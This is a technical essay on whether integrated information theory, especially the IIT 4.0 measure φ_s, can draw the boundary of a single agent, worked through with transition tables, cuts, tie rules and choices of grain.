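# Integrated information and the boundaries of agents: can a statistical partition identify a single agent?

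## The problem of drawing a line around an agent

Integrated information is a measure of how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, proposed it as a measure of consciousness. Some researchers have since used it to try to determine which parts of the world form one agent and which belong to that agent's surroundings. An agent, in this literature, is roughly a system that acts on its own in some environment, according to goals or norms. These researchers list the parts, score every set of parts that might be a single agent, and draw the boundary around a set that scores higher than every set overlapping it.

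*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) collects cases where no surface clearly marks the boundary, unlike a dog's skin or a bacterium's cell wall, which may make the calculation seem unnecessary. A microbial mat is a loose group of microbes with no membrane around the whole. An ant colony consists of separate bodies, sometimes in groups that do not touch, and in many species most workers never reproduce, yet the colony as a whole adapts when conditions change. Even the human body is a mixture, with about 37 trillion microbes alongside 30 trillion human cells. An agent may also extend beyond its body. *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, 2018) points to work on people handling tools, in which person and tool behave as one extended device while the handling goes smoothly. An interruption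 can break up this device, which can form again afterwards.

The problem in these cases is that an observer can draw as many candidate boundaries as she likes. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), give the example of a desk. Someone may call the table, pen, paper, computer and lamp one "workplace" system, but no force or process binds those objects together or separates them from the rest of the office. The parts of a clock do hold together physically, but someone who wants to know the time still has to decide what belongs to the clock as a clock.

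They argue that an agent cannot get its boundary from an observer. If a system counts as one thing only because an observer says so, the observer must already be one thing, so somebody has to draw a line around the observer, and so on without end. They conclude that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. But the argument shows only that at least one individual must exist without an observer's help. A robot whose limits its designer chose might still be an agent of some sort. The argument does explain why calculating a boundary appeals to people in this field. A procedure that derived a boundary from a system's causal workings would leave the observer much less to decide.

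### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an agent must meet three conditions. *Individuality* requires that the system define itself as something distinct from its environment. *Interactional asymmetry* requires that it be an active source of its dealings with that environment and not only undergo them. *Normativity* requires that it regulate those dealings by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. They try the conditions on five cases:

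| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten, while its mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest condition to define. Energy use can't be the test, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind carries it. Correlation can't be the test either, because a person diving into the sea and a person falling off a cliff go through nearly the same physical events for most of the descent, and statistics on those events would hardly distinguish the two.

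Barandiaran and colleagues distinguish an agent from its environment by the agent's control over the conditions of their interaction. The equations dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E) treat the two symmetrically, where S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the conditions under which they interact. A further equation, Δp = H_T(S), introduces the asymmetry by having the agent's own state change p, some subset of Q, during an interval T. For example, a diver uses their muscles to go from standing on a ledge to free fall, while someone who accidentally falls does not.

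A boundary drawn by integrated information bears directly on individuality, but researchers disagree about whether it also bears on asymmetry and normativity. Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, hope it can show more than individuality. They argue that the same analysis reveals a system's control over its own internal state, though they think the proposal still needs validation. Aguilera and colleagues are more cautious at the start. They accept a high integrated information score as a good indicator of individuality, but say further steps are needed before the individual counts as an agent.

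They also check whether the boundary moves. In their simulations, the agent alone has the highest score at some moments, and the agent together with its environment has it at others. They interpret this alternation as the agent opening and closing its coupling to the world. That would be a form of asymmetry, but the scores depend on the state of the whole arrangement, including the environment, so the alternation does not by itself establish that the agent controls it. Their measure also does not include norms. When they evolved simulated agents to stay in the light, the goal came from their own fitness function, and Barandiaran and colleagues do not count norms supplied by an observer.

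### Boundaries and cuts

In this field, "partition" can mean either a boundary or a cut. A boundary separates a candidate system, meaning any set of parts that might be a single agent, from everything outside it. A cut divides the parts within a candidate system from each other. The researcher replaces the signals between some of the parts with noise and measures how much difference that makes. With three parts A, B and C, there are four candidate systems of two or more parts (AB, AC, BC and ABC), so there are four places to put a boundary. Within ABC, there are three ways to cut the system in two (A from BC, B from AC, and C from AB).

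Tononi illustrates the cut with a digital camera whose sensor chip holds a million photodiodes. If each photodiode can be on or off, the chip has 2^1,000,000 possible states. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so cutting the chip into a million separate pieces would not change the camera's performance. The chip therefore has no integration, although an observer may well draw a boundary around it and call it one system.

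Most systems fall between that chip and a fully integrated whole, and some cuts damage them more than others. Researchers therefore score a candidate system by the cut that does the least damage, which *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) likens to the weakest link in a chain. The paper also explains why the search for that cut usually includes a correction for size. Two parts cannot share more information than the smaller one holds, so without a correction the search would favour cutting off one tiny part. In a later version, *System Integrated Information* (2023), a cut may divide the system into two or more parts, and each part may lose its inputs, its outputs or both.

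*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find the boundary by comparing patches of matter. Researchers cut each patch internally to find its score, and a patch qualifies only if it outscores every patch that overlaps it.

### Units, states and the transition table

The calculation starts from units, the smallest parts in a model. Each unit has at least two possible states, such as on and off, and the system's state is the combination of all its units' states. A transition table lists the probability of each next state given each present state.

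Take two units, A and B, that change in discrete time steps. At each step A copies the state B had a moment earlier and B copies the state A had, but each of them independently makes an error one time in ten. If 01 stands for "A off, B on", the table looks like this:

| Present state | Next 00 | Next 01 | Next 10 | Next 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 01 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
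| 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Entropy and mutual information, two quantities from information theory, can be used to calculate from such a table how strongly the units depend on each other. Entropy measures uncertainty. For outcomes with probabilities p_i, it is H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin, about 2.58 bits for a fair die and 0 for an outcome that is certain. Mutual information, I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B), measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, where H(A,B) is the entropy of the two together.

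Suppose a researcher sets A on or off by tossing a coin and looks at B one step later. A and B are each on half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The four combinations of their states have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which give a joint entropy of about 1.47 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.47, or about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if there were no copying errors and zero if B did not depend on A.

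### Watching and intervening

In that example, the researcher set the state of A. Just observing the system would have been easier and is enough for many purposes, but it can be very misleading when two units share a cause.

Consider a second pair in which neither unit affects the other. A third unit, C, keeps its state nine times in ten and otherwise flips. At every step both A and B copy C, without errors. Here are the results for both pairs, in bits of mutual information, once each has run for a while:

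| What the researcher compares | A and B copy each other | A and B both copy C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B at the same moment, watching | 0 | 1 |
| A now and B one step later, watching | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| A set by coin toss and B one step later | 0.53 | 0 |

Comparing simultaneous states would identify the wrong pair as connected. The time lag gives the two pairs equal scores, which still doesn't show which one is connected. The score reflects A's effect on B only when the researcher sets A. The researcher could also record the common cause C and correct for it, but this works only for common causes someone has thought to record.

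Another weakness of watching is that a system left to itself may never pass through all its possible states, as *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (2021) describes. If the two units that copy each other made no errors and both began off, they would stay off forever. The record would contain no entropy and hence no mutual information, even though each unit completely determines the other. A researcher could discover the connection in a single step by setting the pair to 01.

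Tononi built intervention into his measure for these reasons. He defines the effective information from A to B as the mutual information between them when independent noise replaces A. This covers every output A could produce and prevents B from influencing A. Current versions of the measure keep the idea in another form. Barrett and colleagues explain that these versions treat all states as equally likely beforehand, even those the system rarely visits.

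Marshall and colleagues think the case for intervention is even stronger in biology, because living things constantly exchange matter with their environments, and a description of how the combined system changes state doesn't show where the boundary between them lies. But intervention requires knowing the system's transition table. In a computer model, the programmer wrote the table. For their model of a yeast cell, Marshall and colleagues could rely on extensive earlier experiments that had established which proteins act on which. Brains are much harder to manipulate. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) found 182 studies that used measures of brain complexity to track consciousness, and 159 of them relied on observation.

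### From consciousness to agency

The idea of finding a whole by the strength of its interactions began in neuroscience. In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that consciousness depends on a "dynamic core", which *On consciousness, resting state fMRI, and neurodynamics* (2010) summarises as a large cluster of neuronal groups that interact much more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. The core must also have a very large repertoire of states, and it need not coincide with any fixed set of brain areas. Sarasso and colleagues note that Tononi and Edelman's measure was based on mutual information, and therefore on statistical dependence. In 2004 Tononi replaced mutual information with effective information and introduced the "complex", a set of units that integrates information and is not part of a larger set with a higher score. Complexes could still overlap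 in that version. The theory has been revised several times since, most recently in 2023. Marshall and colleagues applied it to biology in 2017 to find the borders of autonomous systems, and Aguilera and colleagues applied it to simulated agents the next year.

Researchers have used the same calculation to identify different things. Tononi identifies complexes with subjects of experience, while Marshall and colleagues look for living individuals and Aguilera and colleagues look for agents. A kitten being warmed by its mother, for example, is a living individual but not the agent of the warming. Barandiaran and colleagues think that a living system that has to regulate its interactions with its environment is thereby an agent, but they do not require an agent to be alive. A network of habits or of neural activity that sustained itself in the right way would also qualify. Researchers can also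 use the mathematics without accepting Tononi's claim about consciousness. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) sets that claim aside and treats integrated information as a quantity that may help to describe autonomous agency.

The choice between these readings affects where the boundary should fall. On Tononi's account, the nerves that carry signals from the senses lie outside the main complex in the brain. This is not a problem for a theory of experience, since people who lose their retinas can still dream in colour. Marshall and colleagues likewise exclude one protein from every integrated system in their yeast model because it sends signals to the others and receives none back. But an agent has to sense and act, and most people would count its eyes as part of it. A boundary drawn correctly around a subject of experience could therefore be wrong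 for an agent.

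## How integrated information selects one system

The current procedure for scoring and comparing candidate systems belongs to the 2023 version of integrated information theory, known as IIT 4.0. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the whole theory, while *System Integrated Information* concentrates on the score that decides the boundary, φ_s ("system phi"). Both start from a complete transition table for all the units under study. The steps are as follows:

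1. Choose a set of units as the candidate and treat all other units as background.
2. Find the earlier state and the later state to which the candidate's present state points most strongly. These are its cause and its effect.
3. Make every permitted cut. Measure how much each one weakens the link to the cause and the link to the effect, and keep the smaller loss.
4. Find the minimum partition, which is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss a cut of that shape could produce. The loss at this cut is φ_s.
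5. Repeat for every candidate. The highest scorer is a complex.
6. Remove the complex's units and search the remaining ones in the same way.

A and B, the earlier pair of units that copy each other, illustrate most of this if they make no errors. A is now on and B is off. One step ago A must have been off and B on, and one step from now they will be in that state again.

### The cause and effect of the present state

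The present state of a candidate makes some later states more likely than they would be by chance. Researchers measure this with a quantity called intrinsic effect information:

ii_e(s, s̄) = p_e(s̄ | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s̄ | s) / p_e(s̄) ]

Here s is the present state and s̄ is a possible next state. p_e(s̄ | s) is the probability that s leads to s̄, and p_e(s̄) is the probability of s̄ when the researcher sets the candidate to each of its possible states equally often. The next state with the highest value is the candidate's effect, written s′_e.

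The pair is certain to go to "A off, B on". Only one of its four states leads there, so p_e(s̄) is 1/4, and the effect information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2.

The formula for causes is similar:

ii_c(s, s̄) = p_c(s̄ | s) × log₂ [ p_e(s | s̄) / p_e(s) ]

Now s̄ is a possible earlier state, and p_c(s̄ | s) is the probability that s came from s̄ if all earlier states were equally likely. The pair also scores 2 here.

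The logarithm in both formulas measures how far a probability rises above chance. The factor in front of it, called selectivity, reduces the result when the probability is spread over several states. *System Integrated Information* gives an example with four units that determine each other completely, so the cause information and the effect information both equal 4. If one unit goes to the wrong state four times in ten, both fall to 1.95. If that unit instead follows the same rule as another unit, two earlier states could have produced the present one. The cause information then falls to 1.5 and the effect information to 3.

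Because of selectivity, adding noisy units also reduces effect information. If a single unit's next state is certain, but would have had a probability of 0.5 by chance, its effect information is 1. Adding a second unit that flips at random reduces this to 0.5 × log₂ (0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5, whereas mutual information would stay at 1 bit.

### Cutting the candidate

To replace a signal with noise, the researcher averages over all the states the sending units could be in. If θ is a cut and p^θ is a probability after that cut, the losses are:

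φ_e(s, θ) = p_e(s′_e | s) × | log₂ [ p_e(s′_e | s) / p_e^θ(s′_e | s) ] |₊

φ_c(s, θ) = p_c(s′_c | s) × | log₂ [ p_e(s | s′_c) / p_e^θ(s | s′_c) ] |₊

φ_s(s, θ) = min { φ_c(s, θ), φ_e(s, θ) }

The sign | |₊ sets negative values to zero, so a cut that makes the effect more likely has a value of zero. Albantakis and colleagues use formulas of the same form, but they take the cause-side probabilities from a separate transition table with a different treatment of the background.

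The theory uses the smaller loss because it holds that a system exists only if it has both causes and effects within itself. The weaker of the two therefore limits how integrated a candidate can be.

There are three different ways to cut the pair:

| Signals removed | Loss | Largest possible loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From A to B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 |

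Removing one signal makes one unit's two possible next states equally likely. This halves the probability of the effect, for a loss of log₂ 2 = 1. Removing both signals reduces the probability to a quarter, for a loss of 2. The losses are the same on the cause side. All three cuts have the same ratio, and the rule for such ties is to use the cut with the largest loss, so φ_s is 2.

### Comparing cuts of different sizes

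With the correction for size, the minimum partition θ′ is the cut with the lowest value of

φ_s(s, θ) / max φ_s(s, θ), where max φ_s(s, θ) = Σ |S⁽ⁱ⁾| |X⁽ⁱ⁾|.

S⁽ⁱ⁾ is one of the parts, X⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of units whose signals to that part are removed by the cut, and the bars denote the number of units in a set. The sum is the number of connections the cut would sever if every unit were connected to every other.

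An appendix to *System Integrated Information* proves that this is the largest possible loss. Suppose a unit loses its signals from m other units, each of which can be on or off. Its probability after the cut is an average over 2^m cases. One case is the actual one, so the average is at least 1/2^m of the original probability, and the unit adds at most m to the logarithm. Adding these limits for all the units gives the formula.

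The following example shows what would go wrong without this correction. A system has two groups of ten units each, with dense connections inside each group. Each unit turns on when an odd number of its inputs are on, so removing any input makes the unit equally likely to be on or off at the next step. Every state of the system has exactly one possible predecessor, so the losses on the cause and effect sides are equal. Three units in the first group receive signals from the second, and four units in the second group receive signals from the first.

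The natural place to cut is between the groups. Removing the signals into the first group causes a loss of 3, but removing all the inputs of a single unit causes a loss of only 1. Comparing raw losses would therefore always favour cutting off a single unit and miss the gap between the groups. With the correction, the cut between the groups loses 3 out of a possible 100, a ratio of 0.03, while the cut around the single unit loses 1 out of a possible 19, or about 0.05. The weak point is now between the groups. Albantakis and colleagues normalise for the same reason. When a few units form a bridge between two large groups, they say the minimum partition should be at the bridge.

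The ratio only determines which cut is the minimum partition. The score, φ_s, is the loss from that cut. If the minimum partition is the cut between the groups, φ_s is 3, not 0.03. So despite the name "minimum partition", φ_s is not always the smallest loss that a cut can cause.

*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) describes a ring in which each unit turns on if an odd number of units were on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. Mayeux proved that if the ring has at least eight units, and the number of units is not a multiple of three, then the whole ring is a complex in every state. The whole ring scores at least 4, and every smaller set of its units scores less than 4. Mayeux checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

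In a ring of eight, the smallest loss from any cut is 1 out of a possible 7, or 0.14. Cutting the ring into three arcs loses at most 4 out of a possible 36 or more, a ratio of at most 0.11, so the cut with the smallest loss is not the minimum partition. If researchers used raw losses instead of these ratios, the ring would score only 1. Its parts could also score up to 1, so the ring might no longer have a clear lead over them.

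### A unit that only receives

The next example adds a third unit, C, to the original pair. C copies A but sends no signals to A or B. A is on, and B and C are off.

The trio's effect is "A off, B and C on", with an effect information of 2. It has two equally good causes, because A must have been off and B on, but C could have been either. This reduces the cause information to 1. C sends no signals to A or B, so when the researcher tries removing signals in that direction, every probability stays the same and the loss is 0. No ratio can be lower than 0, so the trio has a φ_s of 0, whichever cause the researcher uses.

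A and B together still score 2, since C has no effect on them. A with C, B with C and each unit alone all score 0. The boundary therefore encloses only A and B.

This result depends on one-way cuts. If every cut had to remove signals in both directions, separating C from the pair would also remove the signal from A to C. The trio would then score 0.5 and count as integrated, even though C contributes nothing to the other two. *System Integrated Information* makes the same argument for one-way cuts in general terms.

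Albantakis and colleagues state that φ_s is 0 unless the candidate is strongly connected, meaning that signals can travel from every unit to every other without leaving the candidate.

Simple sensors and motors do not meet this condition. The world sets the state of a basic light sensor, which passes it inwards, and nothing inside the agent changes it. A basic motor gets its state from inside the agent and acts only on the world. A candidate that contains either one can be cut without changing how its units affect one another, so it scores 0, however closely its other units interact.

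A robot's motors affect its sensors through the world. When the robot turns its wheels, for example, its camera picks up a different view. But the world is outside the candidate and counts as background. The researcher could add the relevant parts of the world to the candidate, but any boundary that included the sensors and motors because of this influence would also include some of the robot's surroundings.

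A sensor can be inside the boundary if it receives signals from within the agent, such as signals that adjust its sensitivity, but these signals must have a substantial effect. If C sent a very faint signal back to A, the trio would score slightly more than 0, and the pair would still have the highest score.

Strong connections in both directions do not guarantee a positive φ_s, because φ_s also depends on the present state. Suppose that B copies A, while A turns on only if both A and B were on. When both are on, the pair scores 2. When both are off, the connections are the same, but A will stay off whatever B does, so removing the signal from B to A changes nothing and the pair scores 0. Barrett and colleagues therefore expect the highest-scoring patches in a physical system to change constantly as its state changes.

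### Comparing the candidates

Several overlapping candidates can have positive scores. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three units, A, B and C, in which A and B together score 0.17, all three together score 0.13 and A alone scores 0.04. The complex is A and B. The trio is integrated to some extent, but under exclusion it does not count as a whole because it shares units with the higher-scoring pair.

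The search then continues among the units that remain. *System Integrated Information* applies it to eight units:

| Units | Connections | φ_s |
|---|---|---|
| F | Strong connection to itself | 0.49 |
| A, B, C, D, E | Strong connections in a ring | 0.12 |
| G, H | Strong connections to each other, but very noisy | 0.06 |

Only weak connections join the three groups, and each group is a complex. The ring shows how the search finds a boundary. If the researcher starts with A and adds the other ring units one at a time, the cause and effect information rise at every step. But φ_s stays low until the fifth unit closes the ring, because until then some cut always avoids the strong connections. Adding F, G or H makes such a cut possible again, so φ_s drops.

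The highest score in this example belongs to F, a single unit that mostly repeats its own state. A researcher therefore needs some reason besides a high score to call a complex an agent. The ring can still be a complex despite its lower score, because it shares no units with F.

Single units also need their own rule because they can't be divided into two parts. The formulas give F a score of 0.49 if the researcher replaces its signal to itself with noise. Mayeux's formal version of the theory instead gives every single unit a score of 0. This doesn't affect the ring in Mayeux's proof, but it would change F's score in the eight-unit example to 0.

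### Ties

Two or more cuts, causes, effects or candidate systems can tie. Moon in 2019, and Hanson and Walker in work on non-uniqueness, objected that integrated information then has no unique value. IIT 4.0 has a rule for each kind of tie, so the question is whether those rules give sensible boundaries.

If several causes or effects tie, researchers use the one that gives the highest integrated information. *System Integrated Information* notes that a tie does not need resolving if every option gives the same φ_s. In the trio above, the tie does not affect the result because both causes lead to a score of 0.

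The rule for tied cuts is more troublesome. Albantakis and colleagues choose the tied cut with the largest loss, on the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". But they justify looking for a minimum partition with the opposite principle, that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". It is not obvious why the first principle should apply when two cuts tie.

The choice has a large effect on φ_s. In the earlier version of the copying pair, where each unit makes an error one time in ten, removing one signal loses 0.69 out of 1 and removing both loses 1.37 out of 2. All three cuts therefore tie, and φ_s is 1.37. If B stops making errors, the signal from B to A becomes the weaker of the two, so removing it alone becomes the minimum partition and φ_s falls by almost half, to 0.76.

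Noise can also move the boundary. Suppose B copies A, and A turns on only if both were on. When both are on, the pair scores 2. A alone scores 1, because it keeps its own state as long as B is on, so the pair is the complex. But if B makes an error one time in a hundred, the cuts of the pair no longer tie, and its score falls to 0.98. A alone still scores 1, so the boundary now excludes B. Any error rate above zero has this result.

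A published example in *System Integrated Information* depends on the same rule. Four noisy units form two strongly connected pairs, with weak connections between the pairs. The minimum partition removes the weak connections in both directions, and φ_s is 0.1477, which is 21.2% of the intrinsic information. Because the two pairs are identical, removing the connections in only one direction loses half as much out of half as many possible connections, so the ratio of loss to possible connections is the same. If the rule selected the smaller loss, φ_s would be about 10.6% of the intrinsic information.

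The paper compares this with a system of three strongly connected units and a fourth connected to them more weakly. In that system, the minimum partition is unidirectional, no other cut ties with it, and the score is 10.0%. Most of the difference between the two systems comes from the tie rule.

Two physical units would hardly ever match exactly, which makes the problem worse for the copying pair. With two units, removing both signals can be the minimum partition only in an exact tie, so the pair scores 2 only when its units match perfectly. The slightest mismatch lowers the score to about 1. Choosing the smallest loss in a tie would remove this jump, but in larger systems the score can still jump whenever a different cut becomes the minimum partition. Mayeux also notes that small changes in the connections can make integrated information jump.

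Some results do not depend on the tie rule. The proof about the ring shows that every minimum partition of the whole ring has a loss of at least 4, so using the smallest of the tied losses would give the same bound. Mayeux nevertheless describes the rule as essential to this proof.

When two candidates tie, both are complexes if they share no units. If they overlap, *System Integrated Information* rejects both and continues the search without them. This can lead to an odd result when, for example, A and C each copy B, and B turns on if exactly one of A and C was on. Suppose all three are off, and the researcher holds the background in its present state, as that paper does. With C held off, B copies A, so A and B copy each other and score 2. B and C also score 2, for the same reason. All three together score only 0.5.

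The two pairs tie and share B, so the researcher rejects them both. The trio then has the highest remaining score and becomes a complex, even though both pairs scored four times as much. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of a complex as a system that scores higher than any candidate overlapping it. Albantakis and colleagues call this condition sufficient, which leaves room for exceptions, but this exception undermines the reason for choosing the highest scorer.

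The objection also applies to Φ, which sums up the structure of a complex. Calculating Φ requires finding the causes and effects of each set of units inside the complex, and Mayeux points out that the result can depend on how researchers resolve ties between those causes and effects. In IIT 4.0 this does not affect the complex's boundary, which φ_s has already determined.

Choosing the measure also raises a uniqueness problem. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified the possible measures by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they measure the difference between them. There are hundreds of combinations, but requiring a few attractive properties leaves only a handful. Albantakis and colleagues argue that their way of measuring the difference is the only one that fits the theory's requirements. Even if they are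 right about how to compare two distributions, that does not settle how to normalise cuts or break ties. They also acknowledge that their formula for causes is not strictly the same measure.

### Changes between versions

The theory's earlier versions can put the boundary in different places. *On a model for integrated information* (Epasto and Nardelli, 2010) describes in detail the 2008 version, which considered causes but not effects. That version measured how much a candidate's present state reveals about its previous state, and subtracted what the parts reveal about their own previous states. In practice, researchers only divided candidates into two parts, and the cuts had no direction. They normalised this difference by the entropy of the part with the lowest entropy, because uneven cuts typically gave lower values.

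The 2008 version includes sensors more readily than IIT 4.0 does. Suppose we add a switch, D, to the error-free copying pair. D keeps its own setting and receives no signals from A or B. When D is on, A takes the opposite of B's state instead of copying it. By the 2008 formula, the pair and the trio both score 1. A system was then a main complex if no larger system containing it had a higher score, so both qualify, even though the trio includes the switch. In IIT 4.0 the trio scores 0, because D has no inputs from A or B and cutting D off from their signals changes nothing. The pair scores 2, and the switch is outside the boundary.

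*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced the next version, IIT 3.0, which required an experience to have unique borders. Three differences between IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 matter most for the boundary.

The most important difference between IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0 is the quantity that researchers compare to find the complex. In IIT 3.0, the complex was the candidate with the highest Φ, which depended on the structure of causes and effects among the candidate's parts. In IIT 4.0, researchers use φ_s to find the complex and only then calculate Φ, as a sum over that structure. The 2023 versions of the two quantities can differ greatly. For a ring of 20 units, Mayeux's results imply that φ_s is at most 20, while Φ is more than 26 million in at least one state. A candidate with a rich internal structure but one weak point could therefore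 score high on a measure of structure and low on φ_s. Ties among the causes and effects of a candidate's parts also mattered more in IIT 3.0, because anything that changed Φ could change the boundary.

IIT 4.0 also introduced the current measure of intrinsic information, which penalizes spreading probability over several states. Including a noisy unit at the edge of a system can lower the score enough that the boundary excludes that unit. Cuts can now also divide a candidate into more than two parts. In the example where A and C copy B, the minimum partition separates all three units. The trio scores 0.5, but it would score 1 if cuts could only divide it in two.

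Because of these changes, a boundary found with IIT 3.0 may not be a boundary in IIT 4.0. Researchers would have to recalculate the older results on model cells and simulated agents before using them as evidence about the current procedure.

Even the two papers from 2023 can give different scores for the same system. *System Integrated Information* holds the background in its present state when looking for both causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues do this only for effects. For causes, they work out which states the background could have been in a moment earlier. In the example where A and C copy B, all three are now off, so A and C previously matched, either both on or both off. Without knowing C's earlier state, the researcher learns nothing from A's earlier state about whether B would now be off. A and B together then score 0 instead of 2, as do B and C, so the trio is the complex,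 with no tie.

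## Choosing the units, the time step and the treatment of the surroundings

Every score so far depends on a prior choice of the units, the states each unit can be in and the length of a time step. These choices make up the grain of a description. A researcher must also decide what the units outside a candidate do during the calculation. All these decisions come before any cut, and any of them can move the boundary.

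Albantakis and colleagues hold that researchers should in principle search every possible grain. In a brain, the units could be regions, neurons, molecules or atoms, and a time step could last minutes or microseconds. Under the theory, the correct grain is the one that gives the system its highest φ_s. *System Integrated Information* considers only one grain for simplicity, so the complexes in its examples are known to have higher φ_s than their rivals only at that grain.

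Exclusion applies to grains as well as to sets of units. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives the example of a brain complex whose units are minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons. Single neurons and whole regions could not then also be units of that complex, because that would count the same causal power more than once.

That is a reason for having one grain, but it doesn't show that the grain with the highest φ_s is the right one. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), which defends a rival theory, agrees that the grain must come from the system's own dynamics, not from an observer, but leaves open the criterion for selecting it.

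### Grouping small units into larger ones

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues studied integrated information across different grains in *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016). Marshall, Findlay and colleagues adapted the idea to the current measure in *Intrinsic units* (2026). They start from micro units, the smallest units anyone can set and observe, and build macro units out of them. To define a macro unit, a researcher chooses which micro units it contains, how many micro time steps make up one macro time step, and a rule that converts the micro units' states into a single "on" or "off".

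Even two micro units over one small step allow 14 such rules. Their four joint states can be labelled on or off in 16 ways, but two of those are excluded because they give every state the same label. A macro unit can have only two states. Marshall and colleagues argue that a third would bring in distinctions that the micro units make inside the macro unit, where cuts between macro units cannot test them.

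Their simplest example is a pair of units, A and B, which are both off:

| Present state | Chance that A is on next | Chance that B is on next |
|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A on, B off | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A off, B on | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Both on | 0.95 | 0.95 |

As two micro units, the pair has a φ_s of only 0.005, and each unit alone has a φ_s of 0. The pair can also be treated as one macro unit that is on only when A and B are both on. To test the macro unit when it is off, the researcher sets the pair equally often to each of the three states that count as off. The macro unit then stays off with a probability of 0.997. When it is on, it stays on with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. It is therefore very likely to keep its current state, and its φ_s is 0.788.

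The score rises sharply even though the micro units behave exactly as before, because the two levels compare different states. Cutting the signal from B to A compares B on with B off while A stays off, which leaves out the one state in which the units strongly affect each other. The macro unit has only two states, so comparing them has to include the state with the strong effect.

This grouping is a form of averaging, or coarse-graining, in which the state of the macro unit depends only on how many of its parts are on. In a second example, A and B form one pair, and C and D form another. Each unit is very likely to turn on if both members of the other pair were on, and its own partner has only a weak influence. With micro units, each pair scores 0.044 and all four units together score 0.020, so there are two complexes. If each pair becomes a macro unit that is on only when both its members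 are on, the two macro units together score 1.004, and the boundary encloses all four micro units.

Averaging works badly when the parts have different functions. A black box instead takes its state only from one or more output units. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with eight units in two mirror-image halves. In the left half, A and B roughly copy G, the output of the right half. C, the left half's output, acts roughly as an OR gate on A and B, and D feeds a weak signal back to A and B. A signal takes two updates to get from one half's output to the other's, so each half is treated as a black box with a time step of two updates and the state of its output unit.

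| Example | Highest φ_s with micro units | Micro units in that system | φ_s with macro units | Micro units in that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.005 | A, B | 0.788 | A, B |
| Two pairs, averaged | 0.044 | A, B (or C, D) | 1.004 | All four |
| Two halves, black-boxed | 0.135 | A, C, E, G (or a mirror-image set) | 1.118 | All eight |

In the last two rows, changing the grain changes what counts as one system. Neither macro description is certain to be the best, because the researchers did not try every grouping. There are more than 10^77 possible rules for turning the states of four units over two steps into on or off. But each macro description scores higher than every system made only of micro units, so the micro boundary is wrong by the theory's own standard.

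### What counts as a unit

If researchers could group units freely, they could manufacture a high score, so the theory restricts what can be a unit. Albantakis and colleagues require each unit to be irreducible, since otherwise it would "disintegrate" into its constituents. Marshall and colleagues state this requirement as two conditions for a macro unit. Its parts must together have a φ_s above 0, and this φ_s must be higher than that of any system that could be built from some or all of the parts at the same or a shorter time step.

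In one test of the rule, each unit scores 0.024 alone. Two unconnected units score 0 as a pair, so they cannot form a macro unit. With a very weak connection, the pair scores 0.005, still less than either unit alone. The pair qualifies as a macro unit only when the connection is much stronger.

A complex has to outscore larger sets and sets that partly overlap it, but a macro unit only has to score at least as high as any set inside it. In the eight-unit example, A, B, C and D together qualify as a macro unit with a score of 0.030, even though the overlapping set of A, C, E and G scores 0.135. The best choice of units is the one that gives the highest score to the system they belong to.

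Two units in the same system may not share micro units, and neither may use the other's micro units to carry its effects. But units in one system can have different grains, and a macro unit can contain smaller macro units. The search starts with micro units, finds the groups that qualify, treats those as possible parts of larger units, and repeats until no new groups appear.

The grain this procedure selects depends on the version of the score. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026), published in the same month as *Intrinsic units*, revises φ_s. It argues that a system which can only go to one next state has no alternatives from its own perspective, and so cannot make a difference to itself. It therefore caps the score at a quantity called intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the system's cause or effect given its present state. With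 this cap, a fully deterministic system scores 0.

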